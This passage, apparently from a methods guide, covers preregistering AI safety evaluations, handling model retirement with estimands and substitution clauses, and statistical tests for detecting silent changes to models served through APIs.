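Even a one-character change to a criterion makes the commit fail. The lock matters most for criteria written in ordinary language, because a slight rewording can turn a failed trial into a pass. If Zhang finds a real flaw after the runs have begun, the old file stays as it is, and a new version gets its own tag and hash. Any report of results under the new version has to note the change.

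Someone who edits the specification can also recompute the hash and paste it into the header, and the check will pass. Zhang claims only that such an edit would be visible in the project's history. The owner of a repository can usually rewrite that history, so the team in the example also registers its hash with an outside service.

### How far the harness can move a safety score

Gringras's study illustrates why the harness should be frozen too. He tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on the same questions in four configurations. Three of the configurations used a scaffold, the part of a harness that combines several calls to the model into one answer. The 2,617 items came from benchmarks for social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy and refusals. This produced 62,808 observations, of which he analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

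| Configuration | What the model does | Safe answers | Change from direct, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answers in one call | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | Reasons step by step and may use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | Drafts an answer, receives criticism from a second copy of itself and may revise once | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
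| Map-reduce | Splits the question into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Gringras had registered an equivalence margin of two points. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the first two scaffolds fell within it, but only four of their eight comparisons on individual benchmarks did. On bias questions whose passage contains the answer, the multi-agent critic cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%, apparently because it pushed models towards answering "unknown". Map-reduce affected models very differently, lowering Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy items by 16.8 points and raising Llama 4's by 18.8.

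Much of the map-reduce loss came from the step that split each question into sub-questions, which usually dropped the answer options even though most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. Gringras traced 423 of these sub-questions and found option markers in eight, although some of the original questions had no options. The final step received the whole question again, but it worked from answers to something closer to an open question.

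To test this explanation, he added the options back to every sub-question for 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA and calculated how much of the loss disappeared:

share recovered = (options restored − map-reduce) / (direct − map-reduce)

| Model | Direct: safe of 200 | Map-reduce | Options restored | Share recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% (75 to 103) |
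| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% (48 to 82) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% (35 to 90) |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% (4 to 67) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% (unstable) |

The answer format probably explains most of the fall for three models, perhaps less than half for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. These shares can't be applied to the overall fall of 7.3 points because the test covered only two of the four benchmarks. The restored version also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped by itself. On the study's project page, Gringras had attributed 40–89% of the fall to the disrupted format rather than a genuine failure of alignment. The revised paper is more cautious and states that the data cannot separate format from reasoning.

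In a separate experiment, five of the models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were higher by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ, but lower by 9.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A parser scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so these gaps don't separate the effect of format from the effect of the scorer. The BBQ gap was 16.2 points in Gringras's post, with a multiple-choice score of 83.0%. In the paper's October 2026 revision, that score is 94.3%, while the open-ended score is still 99.2%.

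The study has other weaknesses, several of which a stricter freeze would have prevented. Gringras registered a limit of 2,048 tokens for the scaffolds, but a configuration error capped every setting at 1,024. He requested two models by the aliases `deepseek-chat` and `mistral-large-latest`. All 2,000 sycophancy answers recorded for Gemini 3 Pro came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The post reported them as a score of 6.0%, the lowest of the six models, and the revised paper excludes them. Gringras also built the pipeline mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus, the drop under map-reduce is 5.6 points. The main finding holds despite these problems, but it concerns bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, and the same figures may not apply to dangerous capabilities.

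### A defect that replication repeats

Freezing a procedure also preserves its mistakes. Xu and Chen first ran an automated search for a better harness around their small model of the biology of ageing. The starting harness let the model think within a tight token budget. The search kept a "rescue" step, in which a second call asked for an answer without thinking if the first had used nearly all its tokens. The improvement held up on a second set of items, which would normally count as good evidence.

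Later audits found that the starting harness had produced no answer the parser could read on any of the 556 rows in a corrected re-evaluation. The rescue had gained its points by producing readable answers. Switching thinking off, which the search had never tried, did about as well using less than half the tokens.

The audits also found that the program calling the model had been sending it the reference answer to each question, as though the model had given that answer earlier in the conversation. Input audits, trivial baselines and a count of prompt tokens revealed the error. Replication could not have, because every replication call also included the answer.

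The token count is the easiest of these checks to automate. The team computes how many tokens each prompt should have and compares that with the number the server reports. If an answer has leaked into the prompt, the reported number will be too high. An input audit means reading what the program actually sent rather than the template it was supposed to use.

A trivial baseline is a score that requires no understanding, such as the score for always giving the same answer. In Xu and Chen's second study, an automated search raised the larger model Qwen3-14B's accuracy on questions about ageing from 20% to 54%. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would also have scored 54%. On questions about ten-year survival, the two harnesses the search selected made the model answer "Yes" 95% and 98% of the time. In the compliance experiment, the team could send the judge a stock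 refusal for every request, which should produce a compliance rate of zero.

Xu and Chen then injected six known defects into their pipeline, one at a time, to see whether replication would reproduce the distorted score. It clearly did in 9 of 20 usable cases, though in seven of those the design almost guaranteed the result. The nine did not include the leaked answer for any of the four models, so how much it distorted the original scores remains uncertain. One of the checks, which reads the inputs, raised an alarm on all seven pipelines that had no injected defect, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but does not prove a fault.

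### When the test is revised

Benchmark maintainers sometimes correct errors after people have published scores. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR moved to a new version of the measurement and put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March, which METR covers in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower the Opus 4.5 estimate from 320 minutes to 256, with no change in the model. A newer model that scored 300 minutes after the correction would look worse than Opus 4.5 if compared with the January figure, but might look better if compared with the corrected one.

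Epoch AI revised the test set of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which Epoch published in June 2026, has 43 problems in the top tier, down from 50 at its launch. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. Models clearly improved enormously, but with errors on that scale, a gap of a few points between an old score and a new one could come entirely from the revision.

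Old and new scores are comparable only if both models are scored on the same version of the test. If a correction affects only the scoring or the analysis, the team can apply the new code to the raw answers it saved. If the wording of some items changed, both models have to answer those items again. If the older model is no longer available, the team can still compare the two models on the unchanged items, but these may be easier or harder than the rest, so the result describes only that subset.

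## Registering the question and the rules for a change of model

After pinning the model and freezing the test, the team in the compliance experiment still has to write down the exact question it wants to answer. Suppose the provider retires the model after the team has sent 120 of its 200 requests in both conditions. The team could publish the result for those 120, send the other 80 to a newer model, or start again. If it waits until then to choose, it may already know which option gives the most attractive result.

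### Writing the estimand

Medical researchers have long had this problem, because patients stop taking a drug, switch to another or die before a trial ends. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug trials, published a guideline on it, E9(R1), which regulators in Europe, the United States and China have adopted. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) identifies four attributes of an estimand in the guideline: the population, the treatments compared, the outcome and the summary measure. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) lists five, adding the strategy for handling events that interrupt treatment.

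Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted the framework to AI. They complain that many evaluations stop at a benchmark score and never state what wider quantity the score should estimate. Their version of an estimand specifies the metric, the population it applies to, the way of collecting data (including what to do about missing or inconsistent labels) and the way of combining the results. For the compliance experiment, the medical attributes might look like this:

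| Part | In a drug trial | In the compliance experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with diabetes | These 200 requests, put to Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Conditions | A new drug or an older one | The request with or without the safety paragraph, at the registered settings |
| Outcome | Heart disease within five years | The judge labels the answer harmful; a request that the provider's filter blocks counts as harmless |
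| Summary | Difference in risk | Share of harmful answers without the paragraph, minus the share with it |
| Interruption | The patient stops taking the drug | The provider retires or replaces the model |

The population row hides a choice, because an AI experiment samples models as well as requests. Write Δ(A) for the fall in harmful compliance that the paragraph causes on version A, and *w* for the share of requests that each version handles. The team could then aim at any of three targets:

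| Target | Estimand | Question it answers | If version B replaces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| This snapshot | Δ(A) | Did the paragraph work on this version? | Data collection for A is over |
| This provider's service | *w*(A) Δ(A) + *w*(B) Δ(B) | Did it protect users during these weeks? | The team carries on |
| Models of this class | The average of Δ over all eligible models | Does it tend to work on models like these? | B can join the sample, with a full run of its own |

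A team needs to test many models to support a claim about a whole class of them. Suppose it measures falls of 20, 12 and 1 points on three models. The average is 11 points, but if the three were a random sample of their class, the 95% interval for the class average would run from about −13 to 35. Sending ten times as many requests to the same three models would hardly narrow that interval. Models from one company also resemble each other, so the team would learn even less about chatbots in general from three Claude models.

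### If the model changes before the end

E9(R1) defines intercurrent events as events after the start of treatment that change what a measurement means or prevent it. A model's retirement can do either. After Google redirected `gemini-3.7-flash`, another model answered requests for it, as when a trial patient switches to a different drug. After an ordinary shutdown there is no answer to score, as when a patient dies.

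The guideline distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. According to *Estimands in Real-World Evidence Studies* (2023), the guideline does not count a patient's withdrawal from a trial as an intercurrent event in itself, though an intercurrent event may have preceded it. In the compliance experiment, the model's retirement would be an intercurrent event, while a corrupted log file would be missing data.

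Hernán and colleagues object that the guideline has investigators list intercurrent events before fully specifying the treatments. Whether an event interrupts a treatment depends on how the treatment was defined. For example, a patient who stops because of serious side effects has followed the protocol if it tells patients to stop in that case. Similarly, a model update ends a study of one snapshot but not a study of the provider's service, so the team should decide which it is studying before listing such events.

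E9(R1) offers five strategies for intercurrent events. The guideline is about patients, so its authority does not extend to adapting these strategies for a retired model. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which version A answered 120 requests in both conditions and version B answered the other 80. In this case, the paragraph lowers compliance from 30% to 18% on A and by 4 percentage points on B.

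| Strategy | In a drug trial | With a retired model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Compare patients as assigned, whatever they went on to take | Keep all 200 requests, whichever version answered | 8.8 points |
| Hypothetical | Estimate what would have happened without the event | Estimate the effect on all 200 requests if A had stayed | 12 points, if the lost 80 resemble the first 120 |
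| While on treatment | Use only data from before the event | Use only the 120 requests that A answered | 12 points |
| Composite variable | Make the event part of the outcome | Count a request that A never answered as harmless | 7.2 points |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would avoid the event under either treatment | Study only requests that A would answer in both conditions | 12 points |

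The treatment-policy strategy suits a study of the service. Its 8.8 points are a correct answer to a question about what users got.

The hypothetical strategy fits a snapshot better than it often fits cases in medicine. Patients who stop taking a drug tend to differ from those who continue, so researchers need strong assumptions to estimate how they would have fared. In the compliance experiment, which requests the team loses depends on the order in which it runs them. If the team shuffles the requests beforehand and sends each one under both conditions close together in time, the lost 80 are a random sample, which they would not be if it had left all the chemistry requests until last.

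Hernán and colleagues criticise the "while on treatment" strategy because it specifies what to do with the data but not what to estimate. When requests are shuffled, it gives the same number as the hypothetical strategy, but the team should register the hypothetical strategy because it defines the quantity of interest.

The composite strategy is a poor fit for model retirement, because a shutdown is no evidence of whether an answer would have been harmful. It does suit safety filters, and the estimand above already uses it by counting blocked requests as harmless.

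The principal stratum is the option whose usefulness differs most between clinical trials and AI safety experiments. Hernán and colleagues object that nobody can identify the patients in it, because no patient can take both treatments at once. A model, however, can receive the same request in both conditions, so the team can list the requests that got past the filter both times. That list may change a little by chance on a second run, and it leaves out the requests that the filter caught, which may well be the most dangerous.

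### What to put in the registration

Besides the model's version and settings, Vaccaro wants researchers using the template to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested during development and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. A team that tried fifteen wordings of the safety paragraph has done nothing wrong, but readers need to know about it because the team may have kept the wording that happened to suit its pilot requests.

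The template requires the full text of every prompt. Researchers also declare which analyses are confirmatory and name the outcome, statistical test and interpretation rule for each. They list every model and prompt variant they plan to use as a robustness check and commit to reporting all of them. If the compliance team registers three models, it must report all three, including any on which the paragraph had no effect. Researchers also say where they will share the raw outputs and confirm that data collection has not begun.

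To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro ran a simulation on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

For each model she calculated an index on which zero means no anchoring and humans typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring, depending on which model they chose. They could even pick three models from different families that all agree, and present the agreement as a robustness check.

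The spread probably exaggerates the freedom a researcher would have in practice. Each specification used a single question, while most studies would average over several, and some of the extreme values may be noise. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and draws no conclusion about anchoring.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

A registration normally protects a study because the data do not exist when the team files it. With a model that is already available, readers have to trust that the team did not run the experiment first. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, remove much of that need for trust. P-hacking means trying out analyses until one gives the desired result. Their protocol has four steps:

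1. Finalise the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, together with a rule that defines which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for a company to release an eligible model.
4. Run the confirmatory analysis on the first one.

The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting thresholds, such as a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score or a maximum share of unreadable outputs. The registration should also cover a release from a new family. In their own study, they accepted general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They excluded small and special-purpose versions and would discard any model that gave invalid answers to more than half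 the items.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers, where any effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so they took the true share of AI-written ones to be zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. They ran 20 models with 11 configurations, some with leading prompts, and counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether the same configuration produced a false effect on the next model.

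| Task | False effects | Did not recur on the next model | Mitigation rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5 to 87.5) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2 to 83.7) |

Thomas and colleagues registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced false effects on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six did not produce them on Grok 4.20. That is 86%, but with seven cases the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 97%. The table's totals already include these seven cases.

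In the diary task, a configuration that had produced a false effect on one model was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next. Of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, 44 (24%) reached 53%. In 12 of those 44 (27%), the configuration did so again on the next model. Many of these false effects were probably luck, since a fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Only two of the 184 combinations reached 59%, which Thomas and colleagues give as the level for conventional statistical significance.

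In the review task, some false effects did carry over. They appeared in 12% of all combinations but recurred in 26% of cases, mostly with prompts that put ten reviews into one request. The protocol protects against lucky results, as any fresh data would, and against tricks that work on only one model, but not against a prompt that biases most models.

Companies release models so often that the wait for the next one is usually short. For a study registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait would have been ten days. In a test with real differences planted in the diary data, a repeat on the next model detected them about as often as a repeat on the same model.

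For a safety experiment, the main difficulty is the estimand. In both tasks the truth was the same for every model, so a result that vanished on the next one had to be wrong, but in the compliance experiment the truth may differ between models. If the effect of the safety paragraph disappears on the next Claude, the original result may have been a fluke, or the new model may respond differently. The new model may also refuse nearly every request, which leaves little compliance for the paragraph to reduce. A team can exclude that case with an eligibility rule, for example that a new model must comply with at least 10% of the pilot requests. Even then, the protocol tests a claim about a class of models, so a team that wants to know about one existing snapshot can't use it.

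### A separate registration for each model

A team can also study several models in turn and register each one just before its confirmatory run. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, did this in a preprint on models that write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. They wanted to know which layers of the network produce the sign, and whether an intervention there can change it. For five open models they froze six documents:

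| Document | Frozen (2026) | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, determinants | 31 August | One of its tests came later and counts as exploratory |
| Qwen | 31 August | Results followed on 3 and 5 September |
| Llama, integration by parts | 1 September | Scored separately: 11 of 12 criteria met |
| Gemma | 13 September | The team withdrew one criterion the same day, before any measurement |
| Mistral | 14 September | The file header still says "DRAFT" |
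| Phi | 15 September | Predicts that the intervention will fail |

Each document contained six predictions with numerical pass marks. The same commit held the untouched test data and the list of layers to target, which the researchers had chosen using different data. Excluding the separate Llama document, 23 of 29 scored predictions passed.

The Gemma results show a drawback of keeping to such a plan. The document specified layers 55 and 58, but layers 58 and 60 later looked better on the test data. Agarwal and colleagues still scored the registered layers and recorded four near misses. The paper's main text can use the better layers, so readers have to look in the appendix for the confirmatory Gemma figures.

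The later documents also used the results for earlier models to set sensible pass marks. That makes each document a better test of its own model, but the 29 predictions are not 29 trials of one hypothesis. For Phi, "passed" partly means the intervention had as little effect as Agarwal and colleagues predicted. A safety team that registers its predictions in sequence could keep one central prediction and its pass mark identical in every document, and add the predictions for individual models separately.

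### A clause for replacing the model

Vaccaro's template allows for studies that must adapt as they go, provided that the registration says in advance what the researchers will do. Her example concerns a pilot: if accuracy falls below 20%, the researchers will add 500 tokens of context. A substitution clause applies the same idea to the loss of a model. This one is for the snapshot estimand, with illustrative numbers:

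| Part | Text of the clause |
|---|---|
| Trigger | (a) Anthropic announces that it will shut down `claude-fable-5-1` before the last planned request, or (b) a response carries another model name or the changelog reports a redirect. After (a), the team completes as many requests as it can. After (b), it stops the same day |
| Eligible replacement | The newest generally available Claude model that costs no more than twice as much per token, accepts the registered settings and gives a readable answer to at least 48 of the 50 pilot requests. If none qualifies, the team uses no replacement |
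| Bridging run | While both models are available, they receive the same requests from outside the test partition, in both conditions and in random order. The equivalence margin is three points |
| Analysis | The main result uses only requests that `claude-fable-5-1` answered in both conditions. The replacement receives all 200 requests and a separate analysis. The team does not pool the two |
| Remaining claim | With at least 120 complete requests, a confirmatory claim about Fable 5.1 between the stated dates; with fewer, a descriptive result. The replacement's result supports a claim about the replacement only. The team may call the two effects equivalent only if the bridging run meets the margin |

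The minimum of 120 gives the team the precision it needs. For a fall from 30% to 18%, the 95% interval at that size extends at most about 11 points either side, just narrow enough to exclude zero. Showing that two models are equivalent within the three-point margin takes many more requests than the 100 in the replication partition, so a team that hopes to do this has to write them in advance.

The team uses pilot requests to check whether a replacement qualifies, because checking it on the test requests would let them see results before choosing. For the same reason, the person who applies the clause should not have seen the results by condition.

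Xu and Chen registered a stricter rule for hardware in their fourth study. They specified the graphics card and driver and allowed one change of both before the first replication call. Any later change would stop the run. They used the one change. Such a limit prevents a team from making repeated substitutions until the results improve.

A clause can work as written and still leave a gap in the evidence. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), the researchers planned to include another company's agent in one experiment. In 120 pilot episodes, the agent never showed the kind of failure they wanted to study, so they dropped the agent under a registered stopping rule. This halved the experiment and left them unable to check their result on an independent model. A substitution clause should therefore state both what the team will do and what it will no longer be able to claim.

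### Objections to registration

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration makes little sense for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Human studies are expensive, which limits how many versions a researcher can try, and anyone who doubts a cheap result can run the experiment again. Vaccaro counts the low cost as a reason to register. She points to reviews of published studies, which also cost little to re-analyse and which researchers now commonly register. Rerunning shared code reproduces only the version that the researchers chose to publish, and once a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can rerun the experiment.

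The objection that researchers can game preregistration is harder to answer. Someone can search widely in private and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro's requirement to disclose the pilot history doesn't prevent lying, but it turns an omission into a false statement that raw logs might expose. Someone could also register many variants and report only the one that succeeds. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, a registration site with a short form, blocks near-duplicates, and that the Open Science Framework (OSF) makes registrations public after an embargo. These measures make cheating take more work. The next-model protocol goes further because researchers have no confirmatory model to search on before registration.

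Researchers have noticed some important model behaviours by accident, and compulsory registration might discourage such discoveries. Vaccaro answers that researchers can still report these findings if they label them as exploratory and then test them in a registered follow-up. That works if reviewers accept exploratory papers and the model is still available for the follow-up. A team that finds something odd on a model that will be available for only 60 more days may have to register and run the second study within weeks.

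The benefits of preregistration are less certain than its advocates may suggest. Vaccaro cites evidence from psychology that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so could differences between researchers who register and those who don't, or a choice of riskier hypotheses. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want AI conferences to make registration compulsory. They acknowledge that it can lengthen projects and add stress, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tried preregistration in 2020 and 2021 but drew few submissions compared with the main conference. The case for preregistration is stronger for a study that depends on a closed model, because a substitution rule helps the team even if no reader checks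 it.

### Proving the date

A registration convinces outsiders only if they can tell when the team wrote it. The common methods differ a great deal in this respect:

| Record | What an outsider can check | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private file or commit | Very little | The date and the original wording |
| Published hash | That the file existed, unchanged, when the hash appeared | That the team had no data yet and did not publish other hashes as well |
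| Public registry | The full text and an independent date | That the team had no data yet |

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) relies on file creation times to show that the researchers froze their plans for three families of models before downloading the weights. This is the weakest kind of record, because anyone can change a file's creation time, and a git commit takes its date from the computer that makes it. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state that their protocols were local files with dates or hashes and that they used no external registry. They also report that some of their registered predictions failed. This is indirect evidence of good faith, since someone who wrote the plan afterwards would have little reason to include failed predictions.

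A hash proves that a plan came before the results only if it was published before them, somewhere the team doesn't control. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) froze its plan at 02:51 Hong Kong time on 1 October 2026 and released the file with its SHA-256 hash and a log of deviations. Readers can confirm that the file matches the hash, but if the hash first appeared with the paper, they have only the team's word for the time. Unlike an open registration, a hash keeps harmful requests private.

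A public registry also lets readers compare the plan with the paper, so they don't depend on researchers to disclose changes. Before the second phase of *IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions in medical answers, the researchers deposited their plan on OSF. The registered analysis excluded empty answers, but in the paper they gave empty answers from GPT-5.2 the worst score. The researchers disclose that under the registered analysis, five of the six models would pass their first test and GPT-5.2 would not.

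A timestamp covers only what the team filed. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) studies what else changes in a model after someone removes its tendency to refuse. Its registration said the researchers would freeze a list of words expressing doubt before the run, but they didn't create the file until afterwards. The compliance team can avoid this by registering the hash of a finished manifest, because a file has to exist before the team can hash it.

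None of the three records can show that the team had no data when it registered. In the next-model protocol, the model's public release date mostly solves this problem, because the company sets the date and anyone can look it up. A team could still have had access to the model before its release, so researchers who work at the company or test models for it should say whether they had early access.

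## Checking during the run that the model is still the same

A returned model name shows only the changes the provider reports, so the team in the compliance experiment also needs evidence from the model's behaviour. The simplest check is to send the same set of prompts at the start of the study, at regular intervals and at the end. If the answers shift by more than chance would explain, something has probably changed.

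The check prompts should resemble the test items but stay separate from them. If the team tracked refusals on the test items, it would see its results before the analysis and might mistake an effect of the safety paragraph for a change in the model. Some check prompts should include the paragraph, because an update could change how the model follows such instructions without affecting its refusals on prompts that lack them.

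### How large a change the check can detect

Suppose the team has 300 check prompts and the model refuses 90% of them. The refusal rate will vary a little between runs even if nothing has changed. For the difference between two runs, the standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) is:

√(2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 300) = 2.4 points

A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 4.8 points. The chance of an alarm, called the test's power, reaches 80% when the true shift is about 2.8 standard errors, or just under 7 points. The test would miss a five-point shift nearly half the time. The team would need nearly 1,600 prompts to detect a shift of three points, the example's equivalence margin, with 80% power.

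The formula treats each run as a new random sample of prompts. Because the team reuses the same prompts, it can detect smaller shifts by comparing the two answers to each one. Suppose 5% of the labels change between runs by chance, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues found when they repeated their opinion questions. The standard error is then √(0.05 / 300), or 1.3 points, and the check has 80% power to detect a shift of 3.6 points. The team can measure its own rate of chance flips by running the check twice on the first day. Comparing answers prompt by prompt also reveals changes that cancel out. If 15 labels normally flip and one day 50 do, 25 in each direction, the model has probably changed even though its refusal rate has not.

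Repeating the check creates another problem. With thirty independent daily checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

If the team compares every day with the same first-day run, the checks are not independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days is closer to 50%, which is still far too high. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by thirty and test each day at the 0.17% level. The alarm threshold then rises from 4.8 to 7.7 points, and a shift has to be nearly 10 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The team would need about 600 prompts to detect a 7-point shift with the same probability.

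This correction treats each day separately, so it makes poor use of a small shift that persists. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats monitoring as change-point detection, which combines evidence over time and raises an alarm when a running statistic crosses a threshold. A classic choice is the cumulative sum. For a fall in refusals, with *k* as a small daily allowance for noise:

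*W*(today) = max(0, *W*(yesterday) + baseline rate − today's rate − *k*)

With *k* = 2.5 points, the sum stays near zero while the model is unchanged. After a lasting five-point fall in refusals, the sum grows by an average of 2.5 points a day. A second sum can be used to detect rises. The team can simulate a month with an unchanged model to find a threshold that keeps false alarms rare.

### Prompts that react to small changes

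A prompt that the model always refuses is a poor detector, because a small change will rarely alter the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for the opposite: "border inputs", for which two possible first tokens are almost tied. If *d* is the first token's lead over the second in the model's scores and *T* is the temperature, the probability of the first token is:

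*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

When two tokens are exactly tied, each has a probability of 50%. Suppose an update gives one of them a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises to 50.2%, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73%, which a few dozen requests can reveal. If one token had already led by a full point, the model would give the same answer at that temperature before and after the update.

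Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending many short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services they tested. They tried the method on 131 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model). In controlled tests, it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

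The method needs a very low temperature, which the latest version of Anthropic's API no longer lets users set. It can also react to changes too small to matter for refusals, so a team that can use it should also keep its ordinary check prompts, which measure the behaviour being studied.

### Comparing an API with reference weights

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked a broader question: do two sources give the same answers with the same probabilities? Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that they do. The user collects several answers to each prompt from both sources, A and B, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

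MMD = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. If both sources serve the same model, an answer from A resembles answers from B as much as it resembles other answers from A, and the MMD is close to zero. The user can find out how large an MMD chance could produce by shuffling the answers between A and B many times and recalculating it each time.

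In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions of five open models that had reduced precision or a watermark. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. By their measure, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. These results are more than two years old, so they are a poor guide to which companies serve accurate copies today.

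A single missing character can distort a test that counts matching positions, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position, and the MMD test flagged the service every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

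Zhu and colleagues' own test compares one API answer per prompt with 100 from a local copy of the model. It scores each answer by how highly the local model ranked its tokens, then finds where the API's answer falls among the 100. If the models are the same, these positions should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. They averaged the test's power over cases in which the wrong model gave from none to all of the answers. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three models and 86% to 90% for hidden jailbreak prompts, but only about 5% for 8-bit versions of two of the models. This is somewhat reassuring for a safety team, since a hidden instruction is more likely than a small loss of precision to change refusals.

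*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods and found most of them poor at detecting reduced precision. Trained text classifiers distinguished the original models from their 8-bit versions with roughly chance accuracy. Asking a model about itself could reveal its family, but fewer than 5% of the answers gave its size or precision correctly. Benchmark scores for the two versions were usually close. In tests on smaller models, even the MMD test had power below 20%. Requiring identical answers was too strict, because no API exactly reproduced a local copy's answers even when both always chose the most probable token.

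Cai and colleagues got the strongest signal from token probabilities, which some APIs return with each answer. The probabilities vary slightly with software and hardware. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Anthropic didn't return any.

### Allowing for legitimate differences

An honest host may use its own temperature, system prompt or penalty for repeated words, so a test against one reference set-up can raise a false alarm. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a company preprint from October, tried to allow for this. Their test measures how surprising each answer is to a local copy of the claimed model. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. For a whole answer, the score is:

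*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

The test first finds the single temperature at which the scores for the whole batch are centred on zero, which corrects for settings that shift all answers together. It then counts the answers with *z* above 3. The alarm threshold is the most lenient result from running the same procedure on the real model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

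Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints they had classed as honest based on the companies' documentation and a short probe. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it with 200 requests in 13 of 16 settings. When answers were long, the test almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform. Low alarm rates therefore don't prove that all 26 endpoints were honest.

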